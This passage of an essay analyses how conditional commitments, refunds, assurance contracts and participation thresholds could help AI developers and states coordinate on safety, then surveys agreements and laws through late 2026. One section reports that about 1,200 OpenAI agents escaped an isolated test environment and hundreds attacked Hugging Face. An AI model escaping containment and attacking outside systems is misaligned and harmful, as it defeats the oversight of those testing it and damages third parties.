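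The tipping point at 0.5 also disappears. Suppose developers expect each rival to sign with a probability of only 0.1. Fewer than three rivals will probably sign, in which case signing costs a developer nothing. If at least three do sign, there is a 97% chance that exactly three do, so the developer's own signature almost certainly matters. Signing is therefore worthwhile at any cost up to 1.95, and the expected probability of signing rises above 0.1.

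In 1984, Palfrey and Rosenthal proved a similar result for known costs. For every equilibrium without refunds in which players randomise, there is one with refunds in which more players contribute on average.

Refunds help most when the standard would otherwise struggle. This table shows how often it works in the best equilibrium.

| Value of success (v) | Refund | 1 must sign | 2 must sign | 3 must sign | 4 must sign | All 5 must sign |
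|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 68% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 68% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 89% | 81% | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 89% | 82% | 79% | 83% | 100% |

If v is 2, four signatures are needed, and costs range up to 1.2 instead of 1, nobody signs without refunds. With refunds, the standard works 76% of the time. If costs range up to 3, it works 22% of the time with refunds and never without them.

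When all five must sign, a developer is bound only if its signature decides whether the standard takes effect, so it can safely sign whenever its cost is below v, whatever it expects the others to do. Earlier, a 1% chance that a developer's cost exceeded v was enough to unravel a unanimous standard completely. With refunds, that standard fails only if at least one of the five actually has a cost above v, so it works 95% of the time.

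### Free riding on a standard that succeeds

Refunds spare a developer the cost of a standard that fails, but not the cost of one that would have succeeded without it. At the new cutoff, there is a 51% chance that all four of a developer's rivals sign, up from 43% without refunds. A developer with a cost of 0.9 therefore still stays out, because signing would bring it an average benefit of 0.75 at an average cost of 0.80. Refunds make the other developers more willing to sign, which also makes it more tempting to rely on them, so the chance of success rises by only seven percentage points.

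Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody's effort is wasted, but a selfish resident still hopes the neighbours will turn up instead.

Tabarrok also points out that residents must at least walk to the town hall to volunteer. If they expect nobody else to go, even that short walk is a waste, so pessimism can again be self-fulfilling. In the five-developer example, suppose that signing costs each company $1 million in nonrefundable legal fees. A tipping point then reappears at an expected participation of 0.11, which is much easier to reach than 0.5.

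### Paying people when a campaign fails

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied refunds when people can contribute any amount. The group gets the good if contributions cover its cost, and everyone gets their money back if they don't. Suppose a shared testing centre costs $300 million and is worth $100 million to each of five companies. If each pledges $60 million, no company can reduce its pledge without losing the centre, so nobody can free-ride. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that, once implausible strategies are ruled out, a game of this kind has only efficient equilibria. However, their players know what the good is worth to everyone. A company that knew only its own value might pledge $50 million and hope someone else would make up the difference.

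Under Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract*, an organiser offers everyone the same terms. Those who accept pay a price if enough others accept, and receive a bonus from the organiser if too few do. If the contract succeeds only when everyone accepts, and the price is below what the good is worth to each person, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. Someone who accepts gets the good if everyone else accepts too, and the bonus if anyone declines.

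In the five-developer example, a bonus of $10 million per signatory raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Its main use is to remove the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a company that expects the standard to fail would gain $9 million by signing, after its $1 million in legal fees. Any bonus above $1 million would also remove that equilibrium. With the $10 million bonus, the sponsor would pay about $5 million per attempt on average, since the standard still fails about one time in six.

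The result is weaker when people know only their own benefit. Tabarrok considers a case where each person's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the good costs almost nothing to produce and the group is large, an organiser who wants to maximise profit will require about half of the group to accept, and the project will succeed only half the time. The organiser earns money when each person's acceptance is decisive, so it has no reason to make success certain. A standards body that wanted the standard to succeed would choose different terms.

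Tim Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested failure bonuses in laboratory crowdfunding campaigns. According to *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says the bonuses "work". He invented the mechanism, so independent tests would be useful. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of his talk, says that in theory organisers should never have to pay the bonus, but they end up paying it about a third of the time.

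The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because organisers can rarely identify many people who value the good above some minimum. A group of five AI developers is small enough to study closely, but an organiser that overestimated how much two of them wanted a standard would still have to pay out when the contract failed.

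### Treaties that wait for enough ratifications

Governments have long used a form of refund rule in treaties, many of which bind nobody until a set number of states have ratified them. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set it to take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

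The second condition depended on countries' share of emissions rather than the number of countries, so large emitters had much more influence than small ones. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries still accounted for 64%, but only 47% without Russia, which was too little to meet the condition. The protocol took effect in February 2005, 90 days after Russia ratified it. If the clause had required 65%, the American refusal alone would have kept the treaty from taking effect.

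For an AI treaty, a rule based on each state's share of computing power would work the same way. Drafters would have to decide which states should be able to block the treaty. If it took effect only once states with 80% of the total computing power had joined, any state with more than a fifth could block it and demand concessions in return for joining.

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, analysed the best minimum number of ratifications to require for a climate agreement. They found that this number was reasonably robust to changes in circumstances, which helps drafters who don't know every state's costs. They also found that including more countries in the negotiations may improve a treaty's prospects.

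A clause of this kind protects the first states to ratify, but only until the treaty takes effect. It doesn't stop a member from leaving later or outsiders from enjoying the benefits.

### Matching what others do

*Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian 1990) studies people who contribute in turn rather than all at once. In the earlier example of signing in turn, the first developer could refuse permanently and leave the rest to bear the cost. A developer that wants to start cooperation can instead use its early move to promise to match whatever the next developer does.

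Suppose that each extra week of testing before a release costs a company $10 million and is worth $6 million to that company and $6 million to its only rival. Neither would test for an extra week by itself. If one company binds itself to match each extra week its rival tests, up to four weeks, the rival gets $12 million of benefit for every $10 million it spends. Both then test for four extra weeks, and each gains $8 million. The company that made the offer didn't need to know its rival's cost, because a rival whose weekly cost was above $12 million would have refused, and neither company would have done any extra testing.

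Matching also deals with free riding, since the rival can't get the extra testing without doing its own share. Five companies could each name the number of weeks they would like everyone to test, and all five would then test for the lowest number named. A company's answer affects the result only when it is the lowest, so no company gains by misstating what it wants. The drawback is that the most reluctant company decides for everyone. If the answers are six, five, four, four and one, all five test for one week. Leaving out the last company would raise the others' testing to four weeks but let it free ride.

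Members can also make their promises harder to break by agreeing to penalties. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) considers two suspects who would each confess and serve five years, although each would serve only one if both stayed silent. If they first sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses, both stay silent and neither suffers the penalty. Fligler proves that signing such a contract is a dominant strategy if it takes effect only when everyone signs, even with more than two players. But his model assumes that players know each other's payoffs, and any player can block the contract by refusing to sign. Such a contract therefore deters members from cheating but doesn't solve the problem of a developer that will never join.

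### Keeping signatures secret

A company may worry less about paying for a failed standard than about being publicly named as one of the few willing to sign. It might fear that investors would see it as less committed to growth, or that a hostile government would punish it. A refund wouldn't undo that damage, but the organiser could keep signatures secret until enough parties had signed.

Cashman models this idea for people with controversial opinions. They sign a statement privately, and an administrator publishes all the names together if enough people sign, and publishes none otherwise. Retaliation against each person weakens as the published list grows. Cashman compares this with an open letter on which every name appears immediately, however few people sign.

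In the main example, a number between 0 and 1 describes how favourable conditions are, and each person has a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. People sign the secret version when conditions are above 0.618 and the open letter when they are above 0.643, so secrecy produces a large coalition in a slightly wider range of conditions. The advantage is small partly because signing secretly has its own drawbacks, such as the effort of checking that the arrangement is trustworthy, which people face even if no names are ever revealed.

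The argument again depends on Cashman's vanguard, the first group, which signs regardless of what others do. If the vanguard could never reach the publication number on its own, a person in a large crowd who expected nobody else to join would bear the signing cost and gain nothing.

Keeping signatures secret until enough people sign loses its advantage in several cases. If the first group is already large enough for publication, there is no failed list to hide, and secrecy only adds the signing cost. The same is true if a longer list doesn't protect the people on it. If the administrator also publishes failed lists, signers are as exposed as they would be in an open letter and still bear the extra cost. A high signing cost can also outweigh the protection, especially when publication is unlikely.

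Signers must also trust whoever holds the list, because a dishonest administrator could give the names to their opponents. With the figures from another of Cashman's examples, his formula implies that people must be at least 96% sure the administrator is honest for secret signing to be better than an open letter. He suggests dividing control among independent trustees or using encryption, so that no single person can read the names if too few people sign.

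Cashman's theory concerns public statements, not AI standards, and his main results assume that no single signature affects the outcome. Secrecy would be much harder with five AI developers. If the organiser announced that a standard needing four signatures had failed, each company that had signed would know that at least two of its four rivals had refused, and could probably guess which. It would be safer for the organiser to keep the whole attempt secret, but that is difficult when each company's lawyers, directors and investors have to approve its signature.

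### Costs that no refund covers

If too few others commit, a conditional standard spares a developer only the costs it hasn't yet paid. A developer can wait until the standard takes effect before delaying a release, but it may have to hire security staff and build testing systems months earlier to comply from the first day. This table shows what happens in the five-developer example if a developer must pay part of its cost in advance.

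| Share of cost spent in advance | Tipping point | Regime works in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 80% |
| All | 0.50 | 76% |

Early spending has little effect on a group that expects to succeed, but it makes starting much harder for a group that doesn't. A standard could therefore take effect several months after the last required signature and require no preparation before that signature.

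Disputes over whether enough companies have joined have a similar effect. Anyone can count signatures, but a company may care whether three rivals are really following the rules. Suppose it thinks that, if too few rivals comply, there is a 10% chance that an official will wrongly declare the condition met and it will have to comply anyway. Its calculation is then the same as if it had to spend 10% of its compliance cost in advance.

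Vague conditions make such disputes more likely. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that the Charter doesn't define such a project or "close". The Charter says only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI and a rival could honestly disagree about whether that had happened, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

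### The antitrust problem

US competition law creates a difficulty for conditional promises between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement to restrict output without weighing the agreement's benefits. Felstead applies these rules to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which all developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

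Developers that each paused on their own, without any express or implied agreement, would face little antitrust risk. A contract to pause together would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they develop and sell. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if the auditor found a dangerous model at any of them. Felstead thinks this could still look like a coordinated restriction, although independent auditors and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh its benefits. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

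Conditional commitments are therefore both useful and legally risky because each company limits its own output in return for its rivals doing the same. A refund may not remove this risk. According to the Justice Department's manual, which Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offence in criminal cases about price fixing, bid rigging or market allocation, whether or not anyone acts on it. If courts took the same view of a conditional pause, companies could face legal trouble even if the pause never took effect.

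The risk depends on what the companies promise. Felstead notes that US law directs courts to weigh the benefits of work by standards development organisations, so a common testing method should carry less risk than an agreement to delay releases. Governments could also write the condition into law, for example with a rule that takes effect once three other countries have adopted the same one. The companies would then be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other.

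### Conditions that can never be met

A company can use a conditional promise to appear cooperative without ever having to act. Suppose a standard takes effect only if all five developers sign, and one of them would then bear costs of $300 million and gain $200 million, for a net loss of $100 million. If signing earns it $5 million worth of goodwill from customers and officials, it will sign as long as it thinks the standard has less than a 5% chance of taking effect. A signature therefore reveals less about what a company would accept when the condition is unlikely to be met.

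Developers that want a standard can cause the same failure by insisting on more members than they need. Suppose one of five developers refuses outright, two will join if the standard has at least three members, including themselves, and two will join if it has at least four. All four willing developers can then join. But if each insists on one more member than it needs, perhaps to put pressure on the others, two require at least four members and two require all five. Nobody joins, although the developers' actual costs and benefits haven't changed.

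One way to test a company's sincerity is to ask what it would do at several levels of membership. A developer might agree to share incident reports if any one rival joins, use common tests if two join, and delay releases only if four join. An empty promise would be harder to make because the first commitment requires only one rival and so would soon take effect.

### Commitments built into chips

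All these arrangements depend on members keeping their word after enough have joined. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose making some promises physically difficult to break. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could check how the owner was using the chip and block certain work, such as any training run that exceeded a set amount of computation.

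The owner could commit the chips to such a rule for a fixed period and could not cancel it during that time. Other companies or states could verify the commitment without seeing the model or its data. Petrie and colleagues suggest that two rivals could each agree to a commitment if the other made the same one. To avoid a gap, both would renew well before their commitments expired, so each would have some warning if the other did not renew.

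It is technically difficult to make chips that enforce one party's commitment only if the other party's chips do the same. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties instead take turns committing part of their chips. If each commits 10% at a time, neither is ever more than 10% ahead of the other, so a party loses little if its rival stops. The last turn could be a problem, because the party taking it has less reason to commit its remaining chips. Commitments that expire would help, since the other party could refuse to renew its own.

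A device built into chips could settle disputes about things it can measure, such as how much computation was used to produce a model. It couldn't determine whether a model was safe, and the rules wouldn't apply to chips without it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they describe several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security. The devices would have to withstand tampering by governments, and every party would need to trust the supply chain. Meeting these requirements could add a lot to the cost of joining.

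Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that software could one day enforce similar promises between AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Agents that developed AI or ran AI companies could commit not to exceed a certain capability level without adequate safeguards "so long as others do the same". A program can check a digital payment by itself, but it needs a reliable source of information to check anything in the physical world. If the commitment existed only in the agent's behaviour, its user could also escape it by switching the agent off.

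## What labs and states have actually joined since 2023

No AI developer is known to have locked its chips into a commitment of this kind. Since 2023, labs and states have mostly signed promises, very few of which take effect only once a minimum number of members has joined. These signatures are the main public evidence of the costs of joining, but they are hard to interpret.

A signature on a safety standard is informative about a developer's costs only if some developers would have refused to sign. Suppose a strict standard would cost each developer between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and a mild version would cost a twentieth as much. If signing the mild version earns a developer $6 million worth of goodwill, every developer signs, and an observer learns nothing about who could afford the strict one. If it earns $2 million, only developers whose strict cost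 is below $40 million sign. Their strict cost averages $20 million, compared with $70 million for those that refuse.

A company may refuse to join because the cost is too high, because it is holding out for better terms, or because it doesn't believe the standard would do any good. Its later behaviour sometimes helps to show which. A company that doubted the benefit may change its mind after an accident, even though its costs are the same. A company that was bargaining should sign once it gets its concession, but so would one that really couldn't afford the original terms.

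### Texts that ask for little

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but the declaration required no tests or reports.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement imposed no duties, so the cost of complying can't explain the refusals. A government can care more about the political meaning of signing than about what the text requires. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. In his speech at the summit, US vice-president JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

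The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Sixteen companies accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anterola and colleagues count every frontier AI company among the adopters, but DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was not one of the twenty.

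Each company sets its own limits, so it also decides how much signing will cost. METR compared twelve published policies, which means at least eight of the twenty signatories had none. Among those twelve, conditions for halting development, the promise most likely to prevent a launch, were slightly less common than the other elements METR counted. Anterola and colleagues add that the policies are hard to compare or audit, which lets a company claim that its commitments are similar to its competitors' when they may be weaker.

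Companies that join the Hiroshima process reporting framework are asked only to provide information. The G7 countries began the process in 2023 and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, invited companies to answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code. Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Seven were Japanese. Japan chaired the G7 when the process began, so some of these seven may have joined to support their government's project, however much work the reports took.

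The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a binding treaty. Ten parties signed it when it opened in September 2024, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Signatories aren't bound until they ratify, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Few AI agreements have a participation threshold, but this one is low, and the treaty doesn't require any of the five to have a frontier developer.

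The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose. A government's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it would be willing to impose on its labs, and it may also be weak evidence of what the next government would do. President Biden's administration signed for the United States, and President Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

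### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more revealing because a signature has legal consequences and one large developer refused to sign. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The AI Act imposes duties on model providers whether or not they sign the code, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. A provider that doesn't sign has to show this by other means and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The cost of signing is therefore only the difference in cost between the two ways of complying, and a company can't free-ride by refusing to sign.

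The Commission's first list of signatories had 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, so a company that complains about costs may still join.

Meta refused to sign the code, and the public record fits three explanations. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. That could be a real cost, and a private one, since it depends on how Meta trains its models and how its lawyers expect a court to rule. Meta could also have been bargaining, as it announced its refusal two weeks before the Act's duties began to apply, while a group of large European companies was asking for a two-year delay. Kaplan also said that Europe was on the wrong path altogether, which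 sounds more like Meta didn't believe in the code's benefit.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. This partial signature is more informative than Meta's refusal because it shows which duties the company objected to, and they were not the safety tests. Someone drafting a standard could learn a lot by letting companies sign chapter by chapter, at the risk that many of them would skip the most expensive chapter.

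### Duties that need no signature

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The California and New York laws both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola et al.).

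These laws have no participation threshold, and a developer can avoid them only by leaving the market. If the penalties are high enough to make a developer comply, its compliance shows that complying costs it less than the market is worth to it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which is much more likely to exceed the cost of delaying a release.

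A developer's support for a law can be evidence that complying would cost it less than its rivals. Anthropic, which has had a published safety framework since 2023, endorsed the California bill before it passed. A law that requires every developer to do what one already does costs that company little and its rivals more. An endorsement could therefore reflect a sincere belief in the rule, an interest in raising competitors' costs, or both.

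Existing laws also make later signatures harder to interpret. A company that California law already requires to publish a safety framework takes on almost no extra burden by promising the same thing in a voluntary agreement.

Australia plans to go further than the American states. On 10 November 2026, its government announced mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover or when they would start. It announced the plan with the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Because Australia is a small market, a developer with very high compliance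 costs could leave, which would reveal more about those costs than signing a standard would.

### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anterola and colleagues point out that the new version also has no category for cyber risk, which the old one listed without setting a threshold.

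The change has two possible explanations under the models. Anthropic may have had more to lose by pausing, because its rivals had caught up and its business had grown. Or it may have concluded that pausing would make little difference while others carried on. Either would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the new text which applied. Anthropic remained a Seoul signatory, so anyone who looked only at the list of signatories would have missed the change.

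In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The letter refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories know their companies' positions better than outsiders do, so this is fairly direct evidence that the labs expect to lose ground by slowing down alone. But they signed as individuals and did not commit their companies to anything.

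The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where it was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up and proposed three steps. Labs would first give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their systems, then coordinate on common safety standards. Finally, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate too.

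Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call. Musk also suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The cost of slowing down had not obviously fallen since the spring. More likely, the attack had changed their view of the danger, or each had become more confident that the others would agree. However, public support is easy to give, and none of them promised a particular delay.

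Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to carry out the first step. A company that lets an evaluator work in its offices gives up some secrecy but need not delay a release, so it can do this without waiting for its rivals. The labs left the time-consuming step to a joint agreement. The models would predict this order if delay hurts labs more than lost secrecy does.

After the attack, OpenAI went beyond promises. It paused some of its training, slowed other development, and at the end of September cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. A leading lab can evidently accept some delay by itself, which casts doubt on the claim that no lab can ever slow down unless its rivals do. This doesn't prove that delay does a lab little harm, because releasing a model soon after such an incident would have had its own legal and political consequences.

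Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call for coordination, arguing that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, as Fladgate reports. Taken at face value, his argument means he does not believe a joint standard would help, but a company that expected to lose from one would say the same thing.

### A standards body and an antitrust suit

In September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google modelled their planned standards body on FINRA, the US financial regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. No law would require AI companies to join the new body at first. The three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The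 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

A Chinese-language account of that reporting, 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The White House plan for a regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The planners had not decided how membership would work or whether the body would run its own tests. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

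Under this arrangement, three willing companies can start without waiting for a reluctant one, which is sensible if three are enough. But if customers can easily switch to Meta or to a free model, the three may lose business to outsiders, so their willingness to start is weak evidence of how strict a standard they could afford. Some people in the industry worry about the opposite, that the body's rules will become a barrier to new competitors, especially developers of open models. Both could happen in turn if outsiders avoid the costs at first but later have to meet rules they had no part in writing, because governments or large customers insist on certification.

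On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. Huamani reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the replies to it on 12 September, and that this would leave subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

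The suit shows that the antitrust risk of slowing down together isn't only theoretical, and US law lets successful private plaintiffs recover three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for some joint research and standards work, but Holland & Knight conclude that it only partly protects an agreement on pace. Every company that joins faces the risk, so it is a linked cost, the kind that can deter a whole group at once.

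The slowdown suit may not affect all the companies equally. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, and on 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A company that could settle such claims privately would have lower legal costs than the others.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let the labs discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Ferguson can't observe the companies' costs either, so he can't tell from the request alone whether a lab needs a waiver to make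 AI safer or wants one to protect its market.

In November, a group of nonprofit organisations sued five developers to block their work on new models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The complaint quotes the executives' own warnings about the danger. If courts allow such claims, companies may face legal risk for racing as well as for agreeing not to race, which would lower the net cost of a standard. Allowing the claims would also give executives a reason to say less about the dangers they see.

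### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Under the accord, each company should have an outside audit and a board review, monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't name the auditors.

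Zuckerberg and Huang had reportedly helped to stop a White House regulator, yet both their companies signed the commitments. This is probably the clearest case in the record of why signing an easy standard can't predict signing a hard one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the commitments don't seem to go much further than what frontier companies had already promised.

Refusing to sign may also have hurt a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that depends on that government's goodwill has a reason to attend a signing ceremony even if it sees no value in the document. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but we could infer something about their costs from that only if the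 White House had asked them to.

People who see the Accord as a first step can cite its statement that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 3 December the companies accepted dates for their first duties. By the end of the year they are to announce how they will carry out controls, including ones that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. Auditors' bills and reports will begin to show what such controls cost, as joint monitoring did for air pollution before countries agreed on targets. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if the government's approval works in practice as the waiver that Amodei wanted.

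The same meetings are the main evidence for the other reading, that the Accord protects incumbents. Six large companies will decide what good practice is, and a later law may copy their definition. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford an auditor's fee that would ruin a start-up. The signatories might also use the Accord to argue that Congress doesn't need to pass anything stricter.

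The Accord doesn't currently keep anyone out, because it places no duties on companies that haven't signed. The charge that it protects incumbents is a forecast about a later law or certificate, and it fits the planned standards body better than the Accord. The view that the Accord is a first step is also a forecast, but the dates give it slightly more support. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 will be a better test than the signatures. If they require something that at least one of the six doesn't already do, the Accord will have begun to place a burden on its members. If only a very large company could afford to meet them, the charge of protecting incumbents will look much stronger.

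### Bills in Congress

A federal law would remove the need for US labs to wait for each other. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its duties vary with a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

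In October Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. CNA reports that the draft would override some state laws and that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

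A company's own draft is more informative than its signature on someone else's text, because the draft sets out duties the company would accept if its rivals had to accept them too. These aren't necessarily the strictest duties it would accept, since a company that could accept the FRONTIER Act would still open negotiations with something weaker.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside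 companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

That last power would achieve by law what the antitrust plaintiffs say the labs may not agree to do among themselves. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The new FRONTIER Act has less political support than the first. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, had not formally joined the new version, which left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

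### Washington, Beijing and the Paris call

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's frontier AI development. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, in which the United States calls the arrangement a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China calls it an "AI Dialogue".

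Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the November round in Shenzhen that the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

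Exchanging views requires very little of either government. The incident channel requires more, because a government that uses it admits that something went wrong and may reveal what its labs are building. Its first use after a serious accident would therefore be better evidence of each side's willingness to cooperate than the agreement to create it. Neither government has promised to limit or report training runs, so the dialogue provides no evidence about what they would accept in a compute reporting regime.

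The Paris call for AI safety and security attracted states with much less at stake. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, along with ten companies, according to BetaKit. The United States and China did not. Signatories promise to disclose what their models can do and to follow common technical standards. The number of members is a poor measure of coverage because both leading powers are absent, although the signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most important developers.

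Britain is trying something similar with governments that are willing to regulate, and wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a coalition on AI. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, which required almost nothing of their companies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the industry-backed principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

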